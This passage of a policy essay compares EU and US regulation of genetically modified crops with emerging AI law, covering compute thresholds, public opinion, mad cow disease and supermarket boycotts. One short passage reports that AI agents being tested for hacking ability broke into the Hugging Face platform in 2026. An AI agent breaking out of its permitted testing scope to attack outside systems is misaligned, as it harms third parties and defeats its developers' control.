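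In the EU, HCN92 needed approval as a GM organism. The Commission approved it for import and processing in April 1998, under the name Topas 19/2, in the last batch before the moratorium. France and Greece then banned it under the safeguard clause. Pioneer's kind of plant was exempt from GM approval, and for many years nobody could be sure whether BASF's was too.

| Herbicide-tolerant rape | United States | EU | Canada |
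|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted gene | USDA review if it contains plant-pest DNA; voluntary FDA consultation | Approval and labelling as a GM organism | Review for a novel trait |
| Gene editing | Usually no USDA review without plant-pest DNA; voluntary FDA consultation | Treated as a GM organism after a 2018 court ruling | Review for a novel trait |
| Mutation breeding | No special review | Exempt | Review for a novel trait |

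Canada, which regulates by product, was the strictest of the three towards mutation breeding. A product-based rule can therefore demand more than a process-based one for some products.

### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Gene editing reached the EU's highest court through a French case. The small-scale farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations challenged a French law that exempted all mutagenesis from the GM rules. They argued that the exemption dated from a time when breeders could only cause random mutations in whole plants. Newer techniques could target a particular gene, and the associations believed that herbicide-tolerant plants made this way were as risky as those with inserted genes.

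The Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed with them on 25 July 2018. According to its press summary, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), plants produced by mutagenesis are GM organisms because the technique alters their DNA in a way that does not occur naturally. The court held that the exemption covers only the older techniques with a long safety record. It reasoned that the newer techniques can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and can produce new varieties much faster than the old ones. It concluded that exempting the newer techniques would go against the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a possible danger before science has settled whether it is real.

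Many plant scientists were dismayed. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Stefan Jansson, a Swedish researcher with a gene-edited cabbage in the garden: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." Jansson's point was that the plant had not changed. The court was considering gene editing in general, and reasoned that regulators are more likely to miss a harmful plant when a technique produces many more new ones. That is a reasonable argument for considering process, but it does little to show that a particular edited plant is more dangerous than a nearly identical one from mutation breeding.

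The ruling also made the legal status of some older plants uncertain. Pioneer had made its canola by randomly mutating cells in a dish, a method the court had said little about. In 2020 France's highest administrative court decided that plants made this way were not exempt. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) reports a second ruling, which exempted them if breeders had long used the same technique safely on whole plants. By then, the status of canola like Pioneer's had been in doubt for almost five years.

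Another canola shows how much can depend on a plant's history. The American company Cibus developed a herbicide-tolerant line called 5715, which Canada approved in 2013. Health Canada's *Novel Food Information* describes the line's source plants as products of the company's gene-editing method. In 2020 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency changed its own document to say that the mutation had arisen by chance while the cells were growing in culture. The agency told Inf'OGM, a news site critical of GM crops, that readers could have misunderstood the earlier wording (*GMO canola the Canadian government comes to the rescue of Cibus*). The Canadian campaign group CBAN demanded an explanation in its *Request for information regarding changes made to DD 2013-100* (2020).

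The correction made little difference in Canada, where regulation depended on the plant's trait. In the EU, it could have decided whether the plant needed approval. The EU relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants in 2026, but not for herbicide-tolerant ones.

### Did the trigger cause the split?

American rules have often taken process into account, so the choice between product and process does not explain the split well. Grossman's *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a comparison of the two systems, notes that process partly determines whether the USDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a plant. For example, the EPA requires approval for the insect-killing protein in Bt maize but exempts pest resistance that breeders achieve by ordinary crossing. The 1986 framework also singled out microbes that combine genetic material from dissimilar organisms.

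Whether Part 340 covered a plant could depend to an odd degree on how the plant was made. In 2011 the USDA told the lawn-care company Scotts that the rules did not cover its glyphosate-tolerant bluegrass. Scotts had used a gene gun, which shoots DNA-coated particles into plant cells, and had used no DNA from plant pests. If Scotts had made the same grass with *Agrobacterium*, it would have needed clearance.

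The two sides also sought similar information about a crop. The annex to the 1990 directive covers toxicity, allergies, the spread of genes to other organisms and harm to other species. The FDA's policy covers toxins, allergies, nutrients and genes for antibiotic resistance, while other American agencies dealt with the environment. The burdens were unequal, because European applicants had to include plans for monitoring and emergencies, while American companies gave the FDA much of their information voluntarily. But Grossman finds that both systems rely on scientific risk assessment and differ more in risk management, which is what governments do with the results.

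The dates also count against this explanation, because the directive was already in force when the EU approved the Roundup Ready soybean in 1996 and four more crops in April 1998. Its trigger stayed the same when approvals stopped. Brazil and Australia also have laws triggered by genetic modification, yet farmers in both countries grow GM crops commercially, and Brazil grows more than any country except the United States.

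European opponents needed an approval they could block. If the EU had adopted Canada's trigger in 1990 but kept its own voting procedure, companies would still have needed approval for Roundup Ready soybeans and Bt maize, because both had novel traits. A group of governments could still have withheld that approval. In the United States, opponents had much less to block, because under the FDA's policy most GM foods didn't need the agency's approval.

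The process trigger still made opposition easier. It put all GM crops in one legal class, so ministers could reject them all without finding fault with each one. It also left out mutation-bred crops, so most farmers and seed companies could carry on as before and had less reason to object. A Canadian-style trigger would have brought some of those farmers and companies into the dispute.

Labelling is the only part of the split that depended on whether the law considered how a product was made. A rule based only on the product itself could not require a GM label on refined oil from GM soybeans, because testing cannot distinguish it from ordinary soybean oil.

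### Four triggers in AI law

AI laws use at least four kinds of trigger: the computation used in training, the intended use, the model's measured capability and the size of the developer. Training computation, usually called compute, is the closest of the four to a process trigger. Laws count it in operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26, ten times as many. A model between the two thresholds has to meet the EU's systemic-risk duties but is not a frontier model in California. Its developer can still sell it in both places, so the difference does not split the market.

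The United States has also used a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using the thresholds as a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination.

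Both sides regulate by intended use as well, as the rules on hiring tools in the EU, New York City and Illinois show.

Capability is the main trigger in Trump's June 2026 order, which covers models that are good enough at hacking. The AI Act uses a broader capability test, which classifies a model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it, considering factors such as benchmark performance and number of users.

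California adds the size of the developer, through SB 53's revenue test.

| Rule | Compute | Use | Capability | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk models | Presumption above 10^25 | No | Yes, if the Commission designates a model | No |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | No | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | No | No | Revenue above $500 million for full duties |
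| US Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Yes, for hacking | No |
| New York City and Illinois hiring rules | No | Yes | No | No |

Both the European and the American laws are hard to classify as simply process-based or product-based. If anything, California relies more on process than the EU does, because it has no procedure for designating a dangerous model that falls below its compute threshold.

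### What happens when a compute threshold ages

The American objection to the GM rules was that knowing a crop was genetically engineered does little to help a regulator judge whether it is dangerous. This objection is weaker against AI rules based on training compute, at least among models built at about the same time. It gets stronger as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

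An early example is V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for each piece of text it processes, and it trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. The usual rough estimate of training computation is six times the product of these figures, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet on many benchmarks V3 matched GPT-4o, a leading American model that outside estimates put above the EU's threshold.

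Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, performance that required 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 a little over two years later. Their data end in 2023, before developers began to get large gains from training models to reason at length, so the current rate could be quite different.

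Suppose a small company trains a model called Wren with 8 × 10^24 operations, and Wren is as good at finding software flaws as Heron, the large model that exceeds every threshold. In California, Wren is not a frontier model, and SB 53 does not apply to the company if it has never trained one. In the EU, the company has the ordinary documentation and copyright duties, but it does not have to assess systemic risks unless the Commission designates Wren. The American federal scheme could cover Wren immediately, because the National Security Agency's decision depends on how good a model is at hacking.

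A compute rule would need a lower threshold to cover Wren. The Commission can lower the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. A lower threshold would also cover many unremarkable models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25.

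Nearly the reverse happened with gene editing. The EU's definition of a GM organism was broad enough for a court to extend it to a technique that hardly existed when ministers adopted the definition. A court could not reinterpret a compute threshold of 10^26 operations as 10^25. As technology improved, the crop rule came to cover plants that many scientists considered harmless, whereas a compute rule is likely to miss dangerous models.

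Measuring capability directly avoids this problem, but somebody has to test the model, and it may become more capable after release as users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to other software. The federal test is also classified, so a developer like Wren's may not know whether its model qualifies until officials tell it.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another solution in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it secures its models and uses them internally. A spending trigger would not become outdated each time training became more efficient, and it would exempt most start-ups. However, it would also exempt Wren.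 That may be acceptable if the richest companies always reach dangerous capabilities first and the government has time to prepare before others follow, but it is risky if a small company can catch up within months.

These differences matter less to whether AI regulation splits than whether a developer needs approval once a rule applies. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not require approval. The MONITOR Act would, so if Congress passed it, opponents of a model could fight its approval in Washington, as opponents of GM crops once fought approvals in Brussels.

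## Did public opinion cause the split, and is there a similar gap over AI?

The EU's voting procedure let governments block GM crops, and public hostility to GM food helps explain why so many wanted to. Europeans were more hostile to it than Americans even before the first cargoes arrived in 1996. But public opinion can't fully explain the bans and the moratorium, because the EU kept approving GM crops until April 1998. The gap in opinion is reversed for AI, with Americans more worried than most Europeans.

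### Attitudes to GM food

In a 1995 consumer survey, only 21% of Americans considered genetic engineering a "serious health hazard", compared with 85% of Swedes, 60% of Austrians, 57% of Germans, 48% of the Dutch, 39% of Britons and 38% of the French. GM soybeans had not yet reached Europe, so most of these people were judging genetic engineering without having eaten its products.

By the late 1990s, 14% of Americans saw genetic modification as a serious risk in food. Since 1995, the figure had risen to 69% in Austria, fallen to 65% in Sweden and 50% in Germany, and stayed at 39% in Britain. The wording of the question had changed, so small differences mean little, but these figures don't show alarm rising throughout Europe.

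Better evidence of a change comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which covered biotechnology in 1996 and 1999. The 1999 round questioned 16,082 people across the 15 member states. The questionnaire described GM food as "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to add protein, make food keep longer or change its taste. People judged whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging.

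Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, sorted the answers into three common patterns. Supporters thought GM food was useful, acceptable and safe. "Risk-tolerant supporters" saw a risk but wanted to go ahead anyway. Opponents thought GM food was useless, risky and wrong. Among people who fitted one of these patterns, the share of opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

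That swing is smaller than it looks, because fewer than half the people surveyed in 1999 fitted any of the patterns. As a share of everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while the two groups of supporters together fell further, from 32% to 21%.

Americans, meanwhile, had barely noticed GM food. In August 1999 only 33% knew that supermarkets sold it, and fewer than 3% knew that soybeans were among the engineered crops, although about half the American soybean crop was GM by then. Yet 81% of those asked in a *Time* magazine poll that January wanted mandatory labels.

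### Mad cow disease

The most popular explanation for Europe's hostility is mad cow disease, or BSE, a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s through feed made from animal remains. British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, and the European Commission largely accepted this. In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a related brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE.

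GM soybeans arrived that autumn, again with official assurances that they were safe. The share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998. Other scandals had also damaged trust in officials, including France's failure to keep HIV out of blood given to haemophiliacs. Around 2000, 90% of Americans believed what the US Department of Agriculture told them about biotechnology, while only 12% of Europeans trusted their national regulators. The two questions were different, but their wording is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

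The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarises the policy scholar Moore's argument that much of Europe's resistance grew out of events such as BSE that had nothing to do with genetic engineering. These were trigger events, which quickly change how the public sees a risk, even if they are unrelated to it.

This explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the 1995 survey came before the BSE announcement. *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (Stephan, 2012) cites earlier research in which a sizeable majority of Europeans already considered agricultural biotechnology harmful.

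The differences between countries fit the BSE explanation even less well. Britain had by far the most BSE, but in 1999 its share of opponents, 53%, only matched the EU average. Portugal and Ireland had the most cases after Britain, and their shares were lower, at 45% and 44%. Austria and Greece were among the most hostile countries, at 70% and 81%, and neither found BSE in its own herds until 2001.

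BSE therefore better explains when opposition became a political force than where it was strong. Stephan prefers to call such events "catalysts", and doubts that distrust of regulators was the underlying cause of opposition, because people who already dislike a technology may come to distrust whoever approves it.

### Food, countryside and culture

Stephan's own explanation is cultural. Europeans tend to see farmland as part of nature and their national heritage, while Americans are more likely to look for nature in national parks and expect farms to produce cheap food. Some support for this comes from Vermont, where small farms and villages look more like Europe's and opposition was unusually strong for the United States.

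Eurobarometer also found that 92% of opponents of GM food thought it "fundamentally unnatural", but so did 57% of supporters. Plenty of people therefore felt uneasy about interfering with nature but still supported GM food.

Spain and Portugal don't fit this pattern. Both have strong food traditions but had little public debate about GM crops, and Stephan admits there is no convincing explanation for this. Patterson and Josling raise a broader problem in *Regulating Biotechnology*. American regulators were often more cautious than European ones until about 1984, and a fixed national culture can't explain why the two then swapped places.

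Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, offers a less rigid cultural explanation. *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares how people in the United States, Britain and Germany decide which technical claims to believe. Americans expect rival experts to argue in public, often in court. The British rely more on people with a record of public service, and Germans on committees that represent the main interests. This may help explain why BSE did so much damage in Britain, where it discredited the officials people were used to trusting. Her explanation is less helpful for Greece or Luxembourg, which the book doesn't compare.

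### Media, benefits and American ignorance

Patterson and Josling found that American coverage mostly emphasised the benefits of biotechnology, while the British and German media dwelt on "Frankenfoods". Gaskell describes how British headlines went from celebration to talk of "Hitler's dream" within a day when scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. He doubts that readers simply absorb such messages but thinks the images stay with them. German opinion does not fit a strong media effect, since Germans became more favourable to biotechnology relative to other Europeans between 1996 and 1999.

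Gaskell puts more weight on usefulness. In 1999, among Europeans who fitted one of the three patterns, 60% thought using genetic modification to make medicines was risky, but only 13% opposed it. People could see what the medicines were for, whereas herbicide-tolerant soybeans saved farmers money but gave shoppers no benefit they would notice.

The difference in consumer benefit is a good explanation of why Europeans accepted GM medicines and rejected GM food. It doesn't explain the gap with the United States, because American shoppers got no noticeable benefit from GM soybeans either.

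Two episodes tested whether Americans were calm about GM food only because they didn't know what they were eating. In 1999 researchers reported that pollen from Bt maize could kill the caterpillars of monarch butterflies. In 2000 StarLink, a GM maize approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells. American concern peaked around 2001 and 2002 and then faded. When later surveys asked Americans an open question about food labels, only 1–2% mentioned GM ingredients.

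So ignorance explains why Americans were quiet about GM food in the late 1990s, but not why they stayed indifferent for decades afterward. The order of events probably mattered too. By the time of the taco shells, Americans had been eating GM food for years with no obvious harm. Europeans heard about GM food and the controversy over it at almost the same time, just after BSE.

### Did opinion lead policy or follow it?

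Officials drafted the EU's first law on GM crops, the 1990 directive, well before there was much public controversy, so public opinion did not cause it. Public suspicion was widespread in 1995, but the EU still approved the Roundup Ready soybean in 1996. European governments changed course only after shipments of the soybeans had made GM food controversial.

If voters were pushing governments to restrict genetically modified crops, the governments with the most hostile publics should have supported the strictest limits. The table compares what each government signed at the June 1999 meeting of environment ministers with that year's Eurobarometer figures.

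| Position in June 1999 | Opponents of GM food, among people who fitted a pattern |
|---|---|
| Suspend new approvals | Greece 81%, Luxembourg 70%, Denmark 65%, France 65%, Italy 51% |
| Milder precautionary text | Austria 70%, Sweden 59%, Belgium 53%, Germany 51%, Finland 31%, Spain 30%, Netherlands 25% |
| Signed neither | United Kingdom 53%, Portugal 45%, Ireland 44% |

Four of the five countries with the most hostile publics called for a suspension. The other, Austria, had been the first to ban an approved GM crop and later joined the blocking group. Among less hostile countries, public opinion predicted government policy poorly. The Dutch and Finnish publics were among the least hostile in Europe, yet both governments refused to restart approvals in October 2001. Britain's government signed neither text, although its public was more hostile than the Dutch or Finnish public.

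Decisions also shaped opinion. When British supermarkets withdrew GM products, mostly to protect their competitive position, people in Gaskell's focus groups took it as proof of danger: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." National bans may have had the same effect. The survey and the ministers' declarations date from the same year, so the table can't show how much of the hostility existed before the declarations.

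Stephan still considers public pressure the indispensable cause of the EU's later reforms. The sequence of events supports this, because the voting procedure was the same in 1996 as in 1999 and so can't alone explain why approvals stopped. In the United States, by contrast, 81% of people favoured labels, but hardly anyone cared enough to make a politician act, and Congress passed no labelling law until 2016.

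### Americans are more worried about AI

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report on surveys by the Pew Research Center in 25 countries. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, the joint highest share with Italy. Six countries appear in both this survey and the 1995 one on genetic engineering:

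| Country | Genetic engineering is a "serious health hazard", 1995 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 31% |
| Germany | 57% | 29% |
| Netherlands | 48% | 34% |
| Britain | 39% | 39% |
| France | 38% | 35% |
| United States | 21% | 50% |

The two questions are too different to show that Swedes fear AI less than they feared GM food. But the ranking within each column is informative, and it has almost exactly reversed. Europe is also divided. In Greece, 47% were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the American figure, and Greeks had also been the most hostile to GM food.

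Other pollsters have found a similar pattern. In its 2025 AI Monitor, Ipsos found that people in English-speaking countries were more nervous about AI than people in continental Europe. In a June 2026 poll by the British firm Public First, reported by GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of views on whether AI would make society better. According to The Next Web, Americans' feelings about AI in general were still slightly positive, down from strongly positive two years earlier.

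Poll results on AI depend heavily on the question asked. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry was high in Western countries. Pew's latest international survey also found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

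This reversal counts against the idea that Europeans are simply more afraid of new technology, since they should then be more worried about AI too. It fits better with explanations specific to food and farming, such as Stephan's. American ignorance also can't have the effect it had in the 1990s, since 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI by 2025.

### Trust in regulators and support for rules

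Americans also no longer trust their regulators more than people in other countries do. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, while the median for trust across the 25 countries was 55%. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats, at 54% and 36%. The American answers date from March 2025, before the government's interventions against frontier models in 2026.

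Across the nine EU countries in the survey, a median of 54% trusted the EU to regulate AI, with Germans and the Dutch among the most trusting. Trust was much lower in some places, and only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate it. People outside the West do not necessarily look to the EU or the US for leadership. In a few countries, including Pakistan and Malaysia, people trust China more than either, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), which reports on Pew's latest survey.

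Majorities in both Europe and the United States want rules for AI. A 2024 Eurobarometer survey found that 84% of Europeans thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that in all 50 states more people worried about too little regulation than about too much, according to dev.ua. Some Americans may feel torn, since 43% told the Pew Research Center in 2026 that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI.

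If public opinion alone decided regulation, the United States would now be heading for the stricter AI rules. There are two reasons to doubt that American worry about AI will affect regulation as European worry about genetically modified crops did.

One difference between GM crops and AI is what people worry about. TechSpot reports that in June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. A government that feared a GM maize could remove the danger by banning it. Banning one AI model would do little to protect jobs if employers could use another.

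The other is that people can see what AI does for them. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" group, 38% of Americans and 53% of Germans, looks a lot like the risk-tolerant supporters Gaskell described, who accepted GM medicines because they thought the benefit was worth the risk. Anyone who relies on a chatbot every day may make the same judgement.

### Has AI had a trigger event?

American concern about AI rose most sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited that December, and 52% the following August. The figure has hardly moved since, at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, although Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that concern among the young has kept climbing. Seeing what the technology could do, rather than an accident or scandal, seems to have alarmed people.

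A more likely counterpart to BSE came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November.

It is hard to tell whether the break-in changed many minds, because Pew's surveys predate it. The American survey closed on 28 June, so its 52% is a good baseline. The international results came out in September, but the interviews had finished by June. A new poll with the same question would show whether opinion has changed.

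The break-in seems likely to have a modest effect on public opinion. BSE killed people, came from something families ate every week, and showed that ministers had been wrong to reassure the public. The break-in hit a platform that most people have never used, and no member of the public is known to have been harmed. In that respect it is closer to the StarLink case, in which a product also escaped its permitted use and most Americans soon forgot about it.

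An event like the BSE crisis could still damage public trust in AI. Trust would fall most if officials declared a product safe and it then visibly hurt people. The federal government now clears some frontier models before release, so its own reputation would suffer if one of them did serious damage. The event might not involve AI, just as BSE did not involve genetic engineering.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

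AI became a prominent issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

That is already more attention than GM food ever got in an American national election. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, most of them about data centres. It also found that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Politicians can draw a lesson from that even if AI was the main concern for few voters.

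According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The issues candidates chose suggest where voter pressure will be felt first. A law on children's chatbots or data centres would respond to complaints voters have already made, whereas safety tests for frontier models address dangers few voters have experienced.

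## What did campaign groups and supermarkets do, and could anyone do the same to AI companies?

Most Europeans who disliked GM food did little about it except say so in polls. A few campaign groups turned that dislike into a commercial threat by pressuring supermarkets. By the end of 1999, every big British chain had promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, although the ingredients were still legal. AI also has many campaigners, but it is hard to find a business that could put the kind of commercial pressure on AI companies that supermarkets put on Monsanto.

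### From one frozen-food chain to the whole market

The movement against genetic engineering began in the United States, not Europe (Schurman and Munro, 2006, *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*). For years it was mostly a network of critics who wrote papers and organised conferences. In Britain this changed in late 1996, when groups with large memberships, such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, began asking shops to stop selling GM food.

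Some food companies were already annoyed. European retailers had asked American exporters to keep GM soybeans separate, and the German arm of Unilever, the food manufacturer, had cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes unless the seller could guarantee that none of the beans were GM. Monsanto and the American Soybean Association replied that separating them was impossible.

Malcolm Walker, who ran the British frozen-food chain Iceland and belonged to Greenpeace, set out to prove them wrong. In March 1998 Iceland promised to remove GM ingredients from all its own-label food by 1 May. Walker (2019), in *We really were Doing It Right on GM food*, recalls that the company's technical manager was appalled and at first said it was impossible. But Iceland found suppliers, most of them in the United States, who would keep GM and non-GM beans apart, according to the farming news site FWi's report *Iceland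 pledge GM-free food* (1998).

The other chains were slow to copy Iceland. That June, the journalist George Monbiot described campaigners' "sinking feeling" that they had already lost (*Counter Spun*, 1998).

Nine months later, large food companies in Britain turned against GM ingredients within six weeks. Marks & Spencer announced a ban on 16 March 1999, and Sainsbury's followed the next day (FWi (1999), *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food*). Sainsbury's also formed a buying group to find non-GM supplies, whose members included Carrefour of France, Delhaize of Belgium and Migros of Switzerland (Fallon (1999), *Sainsbury Forms Group to Eliminate GM Ingredients*). Tesco, the biggest British chain, held out until late April, when it gave in on the same day as Unilever, hours after a cabinet minister had defended GM food to MPs. Tesco also agreed to look for suppliers together with Greenpeace (Waugh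 (1999), *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*).

Suppliers had to follow, because a retailer decides what goes into the food that carries its name. *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002) describes how this worked across borders. The two largest Dutch retailers asked their suppliers only to label GM ingredients, but most suppliers changed their recipes instead. French companies that owned Spanish supermarkets took their non-GM policy to Spain. German retailers warned French farmers that they would not buy GM maize. Farmers outside the EU also avoided GM seed in case European buyers refused the harvest.

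The campaign was much less successful with animal feed. In 2000 Iceland bought 6,000 tonnes of non-GM soya for its meat suppliers, and Greenpeace (2000) announced that a "race" was on among food companies. But feed takes far more grain than food does, and keeping that much separate is expensive. Walker admits that Iceland and most of its rivals later allowed GM feed again.

### Why the supermarkets gave way

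Levidow and Bijman emphasize own-brand products most. A supermarket that sells soup under its own name takes the blame if customers think something is wrong with the soup. British chains sold a lot of own-brand food and competed on its quality, so they could not treat GM ingredients as the manufacturer's problem.

Removing the ingredients was also fairly cheap. Only a little over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize. At Marks & Spencer, 100 of 3,000 products did, according to a survey of the chains in The Independent. Non-GM beans were available, and most retailers didn't charge customers extra.

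Supermarkets had almost nothing to lose by banning GM ingredients, which attracted no shoppers, so a small number of complaints was enough to prompt a ban. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the ban. When the peers asked how many, the answer was a small percentage, but even fewer had asked for GM food (The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*).

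A purée made from GM tomatoes doesn't fit this account. British shops sold it clearly labelled and about 18% cheaper than ordinary purée, and in the summer of 1996 it outsold its competitors. Sainsbury's still dropped it in 1999, apparently because the chain had decided to remove GM ingredients from all its own-brand products, and an exception would have been awkward to explain.

Rachel Schurman and William Munro's book *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), as summarised in Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018), also points to the structure of the industry. Two decades of mergers had left Europe with a few large supermarket chains in fierce competition, which made them "both very powerful and very vulnerable". They could force changes on food manufacturers, who needed shelf space, but each chain was afraid of losing customers to the others. Monsanto could not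 put the same pressure on the supermarkets, because they could get soya elsewhere.

Once most chains had responded, campaigners criticised Tesco as the only big chain still refusing to do so. The buying group then made non-GM food a common standard, so no chain had to compete on how pure its soya was.

### Monsanto's advertising and the leaked poll

Monsanto spent £1 million on advertisements in the British press in the summer of 1998. It was also paying Stan Greenberg, who had polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to track opinion. Greenpeace obtained his findings that November. They showed that the share of Britons who found GM ingredients unacceptable had risen from 44% before the summer to 51% after it.

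These figures show that the advertisements failed to stop opinion moving against Monsanto. They don't prove that the advertising backfired, although people often cite them as proof. *Public rejects genetically modified food* (McCarthy, 1998) reports an earlier figure from the same research, 35% in 1997, so opinion was already moving against Monsanto before the first advertisement appeared. The Prince of Wales also attacked GM food that year, and the government's wildlife agency called for a three-year halt to commercial planting.

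In late September, the pollster Greenberg's team interviewed senior staff at six chains, including Tesco and Marks & Spencer. Greenberg noted that they resented Monsanto for leaving them to win over the public. According to the extracts in edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*, they were "very open to a moratorium that would get them off the front lines", and would have preferred the government to act. Greenberg also found that focus groups liked a seed less after being told that British food safety agencies had approved it.

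The first national bans came a year before Iceland's announcement, so the retailers did not start the political reaction. But when environment ministers met in June 1999, the big food companies had just stopped using GM ingredients. Any minister who wanted to restart approvals would have been defending seed companies that had lost their best customers. Levidow and Bijman note that some companies were voluntarily labelling highly refined GM ingredients before the Commission proposed in 2001 to make such labels compulsory.

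Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain at the time, later told Reuters Events that the campaign won because its science was right, not because of anyone's advertising. But the EU's scientific committees had not found the case for the national bans convincing. The supermarkets' decisions are easier to explain, because a retailer could see that GM food was bad for business without believing it was dangerous.

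### Why American campaigns won less

American and British activists used similar arguments and many of the same tactics. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) concludes that the American activists had a negligible impact, while the British movement effectively closed its country's market.

Part of the reason was that a few chains dominated grocery sales in Britain but not in America. According to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a blog's summary of that article, the four largest food retailers had 27% of American grocery sales, compared with over 70% in Britain. *The Economic Cost of Food Monopolies* gives a lower American figure, 22% in 1998. Campaigners therefore had many more chains to persuade in America, and persuading any one of them changed much less. American supermarkets also tended to side with food manufacturers against labelling, and competed more on price and convenience.

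*Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) argues that campaigns in Europe split food companies from seed companies. In the United States, farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers stayed on the same side. They also had money to fight labelling rules. CALPIRG Education Fund (2014), which supports labelling, says opponents spent $20 million to defeat one ballot measure on GM labels in Washington State.

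American campaigners did win when they found buyers that, like British supermarkets, had famous brands and could replace what they gave up. McDonald's told its biggest potato supplier that it did not want Monsanto's insect-resistant potato, as Boston Review recounts, and the potato soon disappeared from the market. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz moved away from GM ingredients in 1999. But soybean oil and corn syrup were in so many American foods, without a label, that no buyer was in a similar position to refuse them.

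### Harrison's guide for AI protesters

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher on a summer programme about existential risk, asked whether protests like these could lead to a pause in American AI development. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours researching the history of GM crops and another 10 researching social movements, and surveyed six historians. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

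The study found some encouragement for protesters, since anti-GM demonstrations were often small but widely covered, and the public was already worried about AI. The main obstacle was a lack of political allies. Opponents of GM crops had sympathetic ministers in several governments, while Harrison could find no party or leading politician in favour of pausing AI. The biggest uncertainty was whether AI would have trigger events like mad cow disease. Harrison thought these need not be disasters, and that a strike by AI researchers or mass redundancies might be enough.

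Harrison doubted that the supermarket campaign could be copied against AI companies. The companies were losing money and seemed not to care about short-term profit, many of their models were free, and people used AI for too many things for anyone to organise a boycott. At best, such pressure might get a company to adopt better safety policies.

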